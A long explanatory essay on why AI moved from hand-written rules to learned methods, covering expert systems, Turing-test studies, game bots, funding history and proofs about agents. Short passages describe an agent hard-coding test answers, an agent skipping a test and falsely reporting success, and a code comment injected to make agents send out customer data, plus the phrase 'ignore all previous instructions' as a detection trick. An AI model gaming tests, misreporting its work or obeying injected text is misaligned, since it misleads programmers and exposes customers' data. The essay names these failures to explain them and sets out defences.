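The tests did a job like PLANEX's in Shakey, comparing the result of each change with what the programmer wanted. They caught the first, faulty repair, although the model had given no indication that it might be wrong. But they covered only two baskets, so a repair useless to the shop, with the answers £18 and £19 written directly into the code, would also have passed.

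### What people no longer have to write

This agent had no rule for repairing discounts and no ontology of shopping, but it could use the file names and comments that programmers had written for one another. An agent doing Lucy's errand could similarly read a clinic's ordinary web page, even if its only statement about insurance was "we take most major insurers". It would still need access to her mother's calendar and a clinic that accepts bookings from software, and training provides neither.

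Agents built on language models still need people to supply local knowledge. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) that a person can permanently add a fact to a traditional knowledge base, but can't do so with a language model just by telling it the fact. If a user writes that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the fact in that conversation, but its weights stay the same. Retraining is expensive, so users often keep such facts in a file that the agent reads at the start of each job.

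This is much less work than writing rules. Digital's factory could have explained its policy on incomplete orders to a language-model agent in a sentence or two, where XCON needed about 50 rules. But XCON applied a rule every time its conditions matched, whereas a model may overlook or misread a written instruction. Someone also has to update the file when the policy changes.

### New ways to fail

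An expert system usually stops or returns "I don't know" when a question falls outside its rules, but a language model can still produce a plausible answer. Lenat and Marcus mention a physician who asked ChatGPT for a source in 2023 and got a convincing reference to a journal article that didn't exist.

An agent can make the same kind of error about its own work. Suppose the gift-card test needs a file that is missing. The model might skip the test and write that the discount now works, without mentioning the missing file. The test log would show the skipped test, but the model also generates the summary, and no rule forces it to match the log. A programmer who reads only the summary would think the job was finished.

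Agents can also follow instructions hidden in the data they read, a problem known as prompt injection. For example, an outsider could add a comment to the shop's code telling AI agents to send the customer list to a certain address. The model receives the programmer's request and the comment in one long text, and may act on both. XCON kept its rules and its orders in separate memories, so a strange order could lead to a wrong configuration but never add a rule. De la Torre recommends running a model's code in an isolated environment with restricted functions. The program around the model can also check permissions before it runs a tool.

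### Unfamiliar environments

An expert system would have no rules to apply in a new ARC-AGI-3 game. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The gap of almost 30 points therefore came from the software around the model. The log that Fox and colleagues gave their agent had a similar effect in the maze game. The standard score is probably the better guide for someone adding a model to existing software, while the adapted score is more relevant to a company that can build the software around the model.

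Either score is a large improvement in eight months, and hand-written rules for each game can't explain it, since the agent has to discover how each game works. Training on similar games may explain part of it. The games are also easier to explore than most workplaces, because they have exact rules and a wrong move does no lasting harm. An agent can safely press an unknown button in a puzzle to see what happens, but not in a company's payroll system.

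## Which methods produce behaviour that people find lifelike?

In typed conversation, people pick a language model over a real person as the human at least half the time, if the model is told what kind of person to imitate. The first bots to pass for human players in a shooting game combined hand-written rules with other methods, including a trained network and recordings of human players. Engineers can give a walking robot a more human gait by rewarding it for copying recorded human movement, but that doesn't show how people will judge the result.

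### How researchers measure lifelikeness

In a blind test, judges try to tell a machine from a person. In a preference test, they rank several versions of a behaviour by how believable each seems. Researchers can also compare the behaviour with recordings instead of using judges, for example by checking a robot's joint angles against a person's. These methods can give different results, because a walk that closely matches a recording on average may still look odd if one arm hangs stiffly.

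All three are separate from competence. For example, a chess program that never blunders doesn't play like a person, because it plays better than any person does.

### ELIZA and the Turing test

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, matches what the user types against written patterns and fills in a template. In its best-known script, it plays a psychotherapist. One rule might turn "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" If a user types "I am worried about my exam", the program swaps "my" for "your" and replies, "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If no pattern matches, it replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The role suits a program that stores no facts about exams or worry, because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question.

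*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) tested ELIZA alongside modern language models. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The interrogators and the people they messaged were 126 undergraduates and 158 participants recruited through the website Prolific. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human.

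| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the persona, its rate fell to 36%, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's 23%. Training had given the model the ability to write like a shy 19-year-old, but a person had to think of asking it to. Jones and Bergen had also tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the best, so their figures show what a well-chosen combination can do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same acting instructions.

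Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it did not fit their idea of an AI system, and one thought an AI would not be so rude. In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22%, narrowly above the best GPT-3.5 prompt, and GPT-4 scored between 6% and 50% depending on its prompt. Judges compare a witness with what they expect of people and machines, and those expectations can change faster than the programs do.

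Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 15-minute conversations, which had nearly three times as many messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time therefore helped interrogators little against the language models.

A Finnish replication, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested the hypothesis that the local language and culture would expose the model. Judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed by the test's criterion, but the sample was small. Even if judges who reach a verdict are right 60% of the time, they would score this low or lower in about one such experiment in five.

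Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that converse by voice, human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. AI judges do better with text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) showed language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which had a human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, so the machines' text still differed from people's in ways a program could detect.

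### Behaviour trees and the planner in F.E.A.R.

Game designers used to control most characters with finite-state machines, in which a guard might be in a "patrol", "attack" or "hide" state. Someone has to specify when the guard moves from one state to another. Ten states allow up to 10 × 9 = 90 such transitions, and an eleventh state can add 20 more. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins et al., 2020) reports that programmers found these machines hard to extend and reuse as characters became more complex.

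A behaviour tree puts the decisions in one ordered structure instead. For a guard, it might have four branches:

1. If a grenade is close, run.
2. If the player is visible, shoot, or reload if the gun is empty.
3. If there was a noise, go and look.
4. Otherwise, patrol.

According to *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018), the usual example of behaviour trees is the *Halo* series of shooting games. A game evaluates the tree repeatedly, trying the branches in order until it finds one it can carry out. Shakey's program read its table for going through a door in much the same way. A designer can make a guard investigate noises before it shoots by swapping two branches, without rewriting either.

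The shooting game *F.E.A.R.* (2005) used a planner to choose its characters' actions. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains that each character had goals and actions, and that the actions had preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. To kill an enemy, a soldier with an empty gun would plan to reload and then attack, because attacking required a loaded gun and reloading provided one. Each action had a numerical weight, and A* searched for the sequence with the lowest total weight. When Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy, the soldier fired his gun and the assassin jumped down from a wall and punched. The rat had no attacking action, so it kept patrolling.

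If a player held a door shut, a soldier would try the handle, then kick the door, then dive through a window. After each failure, the program recorded the obstacle and planned again. It could do this reliably because the game stored the position of every door and window, whereas Shakey had to work them out from a camera.

Players also saw soldiers flank them, though nobody had programmed flanking. A soldier whose hiding place was no longer safe ran to the nearest one he knew of. If a wall was in the way, he took a back route and came out beside the player. The last survivor of a squad might call for reinforcements. The call did nothing, but the player would soon meet more enemies and assume that they had answered it. The program chose the soldiers' actions before it chose their dialogue, but one player was impressed that the soldiers obeyed each other's orders.

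This is good evidence that a small planner and some well-placed dialogue can give the impression of teamwork. It is weaker evidence of progress in lifelike behaviour, because nobody ran a blind test and Orkin remarks that many players were reminded of the marines in the 1998 game *Half-Life*.

Designers had practical reasons to keep writing behaviour by hand. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) lists code reuse, the ability to add functions gradually and efficient testing. Champandard and Dunstan, in *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, add full control over behaviour and performance. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, warned that complex characters are hard to direct and can leave the player with a "murky experience". A game enemy has to be entertaining to fight, which often means that players can read its behaviour and beat it. If testers find that a guard notices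 the player too soon, a designer can change one number in a tree, while a trained network might need more training, which could also change the guard's other behaviour.

### The 2012 BotPrize

The BotPrize was a Turing test for programs that played *Unreal Tournament 2004*, another shooting game. *UT^2*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the rules that organisers introduced in 2010. People and bots played together, and each carried a special gun for tagging an opponent as human or bot. A correct tag killed the opponent and earned the shooter ten points, while a wrong one killed the shooter, who also lost ten points. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of tags received that marked the player as human. That year the people averaged about 50%, and the best bot scored 32%, lower than any of the people.

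Two years later, two bots passed 50%. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, reports 52.2% for MirrorBot, 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2, and 36% for the next bot. The human players averaged only 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

These percentages come from small samples. MirrorBot was tagged "human" in 12 of 23 tags and UT^2 in 14 of 27, so one fewer would have put either bot below 50%. UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest a month earlier, which makes pure luck less likely. But the judges mistook people for bots more than half the time, so the bots' lead over the human players partly reflects the judges' wrong ideas about how people play.

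UT^2 chose its actions from a prioritised list, much like a behaviour tree. Getting unstuck had the highest priority because Schrum and colleagues considered a character jammed against a wall very bot-like. Lower priorities included fetching weapons, judging opponents, fighting and exploring. The bot also occasionally stood back and watched other players, as people in the contest did.

A neural network controlled UT^2's movements in a fight. The researchers trained it by neuroevolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best. Networks scored well for dealing a lot of damage, taking little and seldom hitting the walls. Jacob Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim, "which is not very human-like". So the team wrote rules that made UT^2 less accurate when it moved quickly or fired from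 far away. Other rules stopped it from backing into a wall or standing still under close attack.

UT^2 explored levels by replaying recordings of human players. The players had run through each level alone, because the sudden dodges of a real fight would look strange with no enemy nearby. The bot followed the nearest recorded path, or used A* search if it had no suitable recording. In the team's tests, the bot also got stuck less often when it used the recordings.

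UT^2's rating was only 27% in 2010. Its makers then improved the fighting network, the rules and the use of recordings together, so we can't tell from the final score which change mattered most. *MirrorBot* attributes much of the other winner's success to a simpler idea, mirroring, which is a form of imitation inspired by human behaviour.

### The villagers of Smallville

*Generative Agents* (2023) used a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated village called Smallville. The program logged what each character observed. It also had the model write plans for each character and draw broader conclusions, called reflections, from the log. When a character had to act or speak, the program retrieved relevant entries and included them in the prompt.

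After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters with questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. They generated answers from the full system and from three versions with parts of the memory removed. Paid crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life wrote a fifth set. One hundred people then ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into chess-style ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

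| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflections | 26.9 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 23.0 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.2 |

Each part of the memory helped. Without reflections, a character named Maria could not suggest a birthday present for a friend, although she had talked to him many times. With reflections, she proposed books on music composition because he was interested in mathematical music. The crowdworkers were a modest baseline, not meant to represent skilled writers. The researchers had to replace the crowdworkers' answers for four of the 25 characters because they were incoherent or out of character.

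The characters were less convincing in the village than in the interviews. News of a Valentine's Day party spread from one character to 12 others, and five of the 12 came. Of the seven who stayed away, four had expressed interest but made no plan to attend. Some characters walked into shops after closing time or into a bathroom that was already occupied. One wife greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him. The researchers suspected that this politeness came from the model's training to follow instructions.

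Many later projects used believability as evidence that a simulation was realistic. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), one review found that 22 of 35 social simulations based on language models used believability as their main check. The paper objects that believable characters don't show that the simulation as a whole is realistic. In a simulation of how a rumour spreads, for example, every conversation might sound natural even though the characters pass the rumour on twice as often as real people would. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) therefore argues for testing such agents against real behaviour before relying on them.

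### Copying a human gait

A robot rewarded only for speed and staying upright may learn to walk in a fast shuffle with its arms held still. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company added a reward for matching recorded human walking so that the robot would land on its heels, push off with its toes and swing its arms in time with its legs.

A common way to score the match at each moment is

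similarity = exp(−k × sum of (robot's joint angle − recorded angle)²)

where k sets how strict the comparison is. Suppose that k is 2 and the robot has ten joints, with angles measured in radians. If every joint is off by 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the sum is 0.1 and the robot scores 0.82. If every joint is off by 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and the score drops to 0.17. The policy can earn most of the reward without copying the recording exactly, which leaves it room to adapt to its own weight and motors.

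Figure combined the reward for similarity with rewards for keeping to the requested speed, saving power and coping with pushes and rough ground. These rewards can conflict. A recording of an ordinary walk doesn't show how to recover from a shove, so a robot that gets shoved may have to stop following the recording to stay upright. The weights on the rewards determine how readily it does so.

The company then ran the same network on ten robots without adjusting it for each one. It describes the gait as natural but reports no ratings from observers. This is evidence that RL can reproduce features of human walking on a real robot, but it does not show that people prefer the result to a carefully scripted walk.

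### Does lifelike behaviour indicate ability or safety?

A machine may pass for a person in conversation without having a person's abilities, although passing does take some skill. Jones and Bergen point out that a model in their test had to seem more human than the real person beside it, which a few slang words alone would not achieve. But the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, whereas Turing had expected them to ask about chess and arithmetic, so that a machine would have to be intelligent to pass. The interrogators' verdicts also tended to be more accurate when they judged a witness human because it did not know something, so a model that answered every question correctly might have been easier to identify.

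Behaviour that looks purposeful can mislead an observer about what a machine will do next. Brooks's reactive robots often seemed to pursue goals that their programs did not contain, because several simple behaviours interacted with each other and with the room. Similarly, a player who believes that the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* plan to flank will expect them to flank again in an open hall, but with no wall to go around, they will run to the nearest cover.

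A natural gait does not show that a robot is safe, either. Figure had to reward resistance to pushes separately from resemblance to a person, and a robot could do well on one and badly on the other. In conversation, lifelike behaviour is itself a risk, because a program that passes for a person can be used to deceive people. Jones and Bergen found that participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at telling them from people. Participants did better when they typed nonsense or told their conversation partner to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either.

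## Were better results the only reason for the shift?

Learned methods took over from hand-written ones in vision, speech and much of robotics mainly because they got better results. But neural networks are as old as AI, so results alone don't explain why the change came so late. For decades, computers were too slow to train a large network, and the researchers who had most of the field's funding and wrote its textbooks preferred symbolic methods.

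### The perceptrons dispute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes the hardware version as a 400-pixel camera connected through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. The US Navy paid for it, and in 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to recognise its surroundings without human training. Symbolic researchers made bold promises too. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years.

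In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of networks with one layer of adjustable weights. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute exclusive or, it would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
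|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

Adding another layer solves the problem. One unit in that layer can detect whether at least one input is on, and another whether both are. The output unit then fires when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layer. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew attention to one, backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to change each weight.

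Many people took Minsky and Papert's proofs to mean that neural networks had no future. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own authority and control of resources. The funding figures fit this account. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the Air Force and ARPA, as DARPA was then called, spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook also dismissed neural networks in two sentences, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

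The dispute probably delayed neural networks, but more money would not have produced modern image recognition in 1970. Suppose a network needs a billion operations to process one picture. One pass through a training set of 1.2 million pictures then takes 1.2 × 10^15 operations. At 250,000 additions a second, the speed of the machine available to Shakey's team in 1966, that pass would have taken about 150 years, and training needs many passes. Backpropagation did not bring quick success either, and although banks used networks to read cheques from 1996, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

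### Government money and the expert-system crash

Most federal support for AI in the United States came from DARPA and other parts of the military (National Research Council, *Funding a Revolution*, 1999), so a change in one agency's priorities could end a whole line of work. When ARPA's money for SRI's robots ran out, Peter Hart, a co-inventor of A*, turned to PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding mineral deposits. DARPA also funded the language in which McDermott wrote XCON. Expert systems get their facts from a keyboard or a database, so this work did little to help robots turn camera images into correct symbols.

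In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI in 1973. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, the Science Research Council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that would unite them.

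The report is blamed in many histories for a collapse of AI funding in several countries. Its effect abroad is hard to separate from that of a US law passed the same year, which barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Work on Shakey ended in 1972, before either, so neither can explain it. Interest in AI also kept growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, though, and the few laboratories that depended on ARPA may well have had less to spend.

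The crash of the late 1980s was much more serious. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. Some companies sold "shells", inference engines without rules, although collecting the rules accounted for most of the cost of an expert system. Others sold special computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, until cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, more than most companies could afford.

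These weaknesses were real, so the shift was not just a change of fashion. Relational databases also moved from research laboratories to start-ups and became a lasting industry. Rules survived too, but as parts of other products. Oracle added rule processing to its database, and programmers wrote similar rules under the name "business logic".

The crash made room for other methods but did not determine which would succeed. Around 1990, the popular alternative was case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar past problem and adapts its solution.

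### Speech recognition and shared benchmarks

Speech recognition was one of the first fields in which data clearly beat hand-written rules, and the winning method was a statistical model rather than a neural network. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its large computers, and a group there led by Fred Jelinek built a model of how likely one word is to follow another. If a sound could be "two" or "too", the program could pick the word that better fitted the one before.

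The group needed a huge amount of text, and got much of it from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. The project is good evidence that results mattered, because IBM did not think of it as AI and had no stake in the dispute over symbols.

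DARPA then changed how researchers measured results. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) base their history on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers from leading AI venues. They argue that early AI had no agreed way to settle disputes, and that DARPA responded to the failures of the 1980s by introducing benchmarks. In a benchmark, every team works on the same task with the same example data, and their programs are ranked by a single score.

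Benchmarks helped learned methods because they supplied training data and usually gave no credit for explanations. If one program reads 90% of addresses correctly and can justify every answer, and another reads 93% and can justify none, the benchmark ranks the second higher, although a city that has to answer complaints about lost post might prefer the first.

Benchmarks do not always favour learning, however. Hand-written bots won the 2021 NetHack contest, and classical planners have their own international competition. Benchmarks favoured learned methods mainly where people could collect many examples but struggled to write down the rules.

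### Graphics processors and company money

Graphics processors were designed for video games, which need the same arithmetic for every pixel. Neural networks also repeat the same arithmetic many times. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Alpha-beta search is harder to divide up, because the result for one move determines whether the program needs to examine the next.

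Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. For decades, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly, but cheap graphics processors later gave them an advantage.

The 2012 ImageNet contest, which used 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, fits the argument well. A vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that the best rival programs had error rates of about 27%, while the winning network from Hinton's group, which ran on graphics processors, had about 17%. Yann LeCun, when asked whether such networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating somewhat, since Hinton's group also used newer training techniques, but most of the change was in the amount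 of data and computing power.

The advantage a method gets from suiting the available hardware is not permanent, because designers can adapt some symbolic methods to that hardware too. TiPToP's planner, for example, adjusts a large batch of possible motions at once, which graphics processors do well.

Most company money came after the breakthrough and increased its effects. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology firms replaced government as the main outside influence on AI, and that their spending on data and computers crowded out other approaches. Senator cites more than $252 billion in corporate investment in AI in 2024. Senator also counts 264 papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), up from two in 2023.

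Money on this scale makes later comparisons harder to interpret, because a method with far more engineers working on it will usually improve faster. In drone racing, MPC caught up with RL once a team put more work into MPC. Similar effort might improve other engineered methods that few people now study.

### What citations show about the timing

Cardon and colleagues tried to date the shift by counting citations. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They found 65,522 publications on symbolic AI, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "tree search", and 106,278 on neural networks, using terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network". For each period from 1935 to 2005, they compared the number of cited publications in the two groups, adjusted for the size of the whole database.

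Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks regained a clear lead from the mid-1990s. Their return came well before the ImageNet contest, so graphics processors can't have started the academic shift, although they probably explain why it became so complete.

The study's counts measure how much attention each approach received, not how well the programs worked. Its search terms leave out many statistical methods that used neither symbols nor neural networks, including the model behind IBM's speech recogniser. They also cover engineering and other sciences, where neural networks may have become popular before they did in AI departments. Because the researchers collected the data in 2018, the boom in deep learning may have inflated the count for older work on neural networks.

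### The bitter lesson and two replies

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* treats the result as almost inevitable. Its argument has three premises:

1. Computing gets steadily cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing power.
3. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then depends on people's time, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power.

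Sutton concludes that general methods win in the long run, even if hand-built knowledge looks better during any one research project.

The second premise is the weakest. Even a huge increase in speed gives an exhaustive planner only a few more steps of lookahead. Learning needs data as well as computing power, and a real robot can't collect data a thousand times faster just because processors have improved. Sutton's examples all come from fields with plentiful recordings or exact rules that a computer could simulate.

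Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human design remained but had moved into the structure of the network and the choice of training data. In image recognition, for example, a unit in a network without any special structure needs 10,000 weights to cover a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A convolutional network, the kind that won the ImageNet contest, can instead apply the same filter of nine weights across the whole picture. Its designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

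Sutton's supporters can answer that this kind of design is much more general than a rule about cats, and that many newer image networks use less of it and more data. That is fair for the networks themselves but not for everything around them, since engineers still write the rewards for walking robots and decide how much to vary the friction of a simulated floor.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) and earlier work, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that learning needs symbols because networks generalise poorly beyond their training. In one example, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 0111, it tends to output 0110, because it never learned to output 1 as the last digit. A program with the rule "output whatever the input is" copies every number correctly. Marcus concluded that AI needs hybrids that can apply such rules to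 any value.

Current systems support part of this. Language models now copy odd numbers easily, so a network does not always need a separate symbolic part to learn a general rule. But coding agents rely on compilers and tests, and the best chess engine still searches a tree. These successes show that hybrids are useful, but they don't settle Marcus's stronger claim that general intelligence requires them.

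### Will robots follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder applies the bitter lesson to robots. Language models first learned to imitate huge amounts of web text, then smaller, better collections, and finally improved through RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path and places them between the two imitation stages. One sign of progress is GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on first-person videos of people and recordings of remotely operated robots, and could then control robots on basic tasks without further training.

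The main obstacle is a lack of data, because robotics has nothing like the web, where almost every new page gave a language model something new to learn. Robots trained by imitation are also unreliable, and Vedder thinks it is impractical for people to keep correcting a robot's mistakes on every new task. The proposed solution is to recreate real scenes in a simulator, train the robot there with reinforcement learning, and then return it to the real world.

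In Figure's home trials, initial training on videos of people made the robot far more successful, which supports Vedder's view on data. The evidence for training in simulation comes mainly from robots that walk or fly. Household work also involves handling cloth and food, and any error in how a simulator models them becomes part of the robot's training.

Vedder expects a traditional simulator, based on physics that people have written down, to work best. If that is right, robotics could develop as language models did and still depend on explicit human knowledge during training, even if none of it is visible in the finished policy.

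### Sun's case for symbols as an interface

*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) offers a general explanation for the shift. Every model of the world leaves something out, and Sun argues that explicit reasoning compensates for these gaps, so richer models should need less explicit reasoning.

A traffic light, for example, reduces a complicated junction to three colours, so a driver can follow a simple rule. Self-driving cars that shared detailed information about every vehicle might not need the light, but it would still be useful to pedestrians, who can't read the cars' data. Sun concludes that symbols are becoming less important inside machines and more important as a way for people to state what they want, check what machines do and write laws about them.

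Sun's explanation has a gap, because Sun says both that reasoning compensates for missing information and that no reasoning can recover information the model never contained. If a map leaves out a bridge, reasoning can't add it. It can only work out the consequences of what the map contains. This is worth doing even when no information is missing. In chess, the position and the rules describe the game completely, but the strongest programs still search because the consequences are too numerous to know in advance.

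Better networks reduce the need for search, and some play chess at grandmaster level without it. But some more capable systems do more explicit reasoning. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a coding agent wrote its own maze search.

Sun presents no data and names no result that would count against the principle. Researchers could test it by giving increasingly capable networks the same tasks, with and without a planner, using the same total computation. If the principle is right, the planner should help less as the networks improve. If it helped the best networks as much as the weakest, that would be evidence against the principle. To test the claim about people, researchers could ask one group to check an AI system's work against a formal specification and another to check it using only a plain-language summary. If both groups found the same errors, that would suggest people need formal symbols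 less than Sun expects.

In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) objects that serving as an interface is too small a role for mathematics. Suppose a town asks an AI system to design a bridge. The council needs figures to check the design, but it also has to decide whether it wants cycle lanes, how much traffic to plan for and who should bear the costs. People often don't know what they want until they have reasoned about it, and Avigad thinks mathematics helps them do that as well as give instructions to a machine.

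### What AI researchers expected

Many researchers still expected symbols to be important inside AI systems. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Just over 55% of the respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning.

One question asked for what the report describes as "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". The answers were:

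| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50% | 61.8% |
| At least 75% (included in the row above) | 24.8% |

These percentages are hard to interpret. If a language model writes a proof and a small program checks it, the checker might count as 1% of the computation or as half of the method. People who work on reasoning were probably more likely to answer, since 79% of respondents said the topic was relevant to their own research.

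Most of the same respondents did not insist on formal logic, as only 37.4% thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. In the wider survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey took place before most of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, so opinions may have changed since.

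### Timing and outcome

Hardware and data best explain why learned methods took over in the 2010s, because networks built on ideas from the 1980s began outperforming other methods once both were available. Funding and academic authority also affected the timing by keeping neural networks out of most AI departments in the 1970s and by tying symbolic AI's reputation to a market that collapsed. It is impossible to say how many years they delayed the shift, since the computers of the time would have held neural networks back anyway.

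Money and fashion do less to explain the outcome. Symbolic methods lost most ground in vision and speech, where nobody could write adequate rules, and survived in chess search, proof checking and compilers, where the rules are exact. If money and fashion had been the main cause, symbolic methods should have declined at a similar rate everywhere. Fashion did exaggerate the change, however. Avigad searched Carnegie Mellon's web pages on AI, including a history of AI at the university, where Newell and Simon worked, and did not find the word "logic" once.

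## What can be proved about a learned agent?

Engineers can prove useful facts about some trained networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Most of these proofs cover a single output over a limited range of inputs. Proofs that a learned controller will keep a machine stable as it runs involve much smaller networks and machines that can be described with a few numbers. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose robot or a language-model agent is safe, and nobody can yet write down exactly what such a proof would have to show, which was also a problem for symbolic agents.

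### Proofs about symbolic agents

A*, the route-finding method from the Shakey project, always finds a shortest route on its map if its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high. To prove this, suppose the shortest route is 10 metres long and A* is about to return one of 12 metres. It must have stopped extending the 10-metre route at some point along it. For that point, the distance so far plus the estimate of the distance left is at most 10 metres. But A* always extends the route with the lowest total, so it would have continued from there before returning the 12-metre route.

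A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal according to its descriptions of the actions. A programmer can prove soundness by showing that the planner only uses an action when its preconditions hold, and that it updates the facts correctly afterwards. The same proof covers problems of any size.

Both proofs are about the designer's model of the building, not the building. If somebody has locked door D1 since the designer wrote the model, the robot can't carry out the plan to fetch the box through D1, even though the plan is still sound according to the model.

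### Would readable AI have been safe AI?

One argument for symbolic AI is that it would have been safer because people can read its facts and rules, but the names in a program may describe only what the programmer hopes the code does. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) called such names "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which criticised sloppy habits among AI researchers. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW. According to Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

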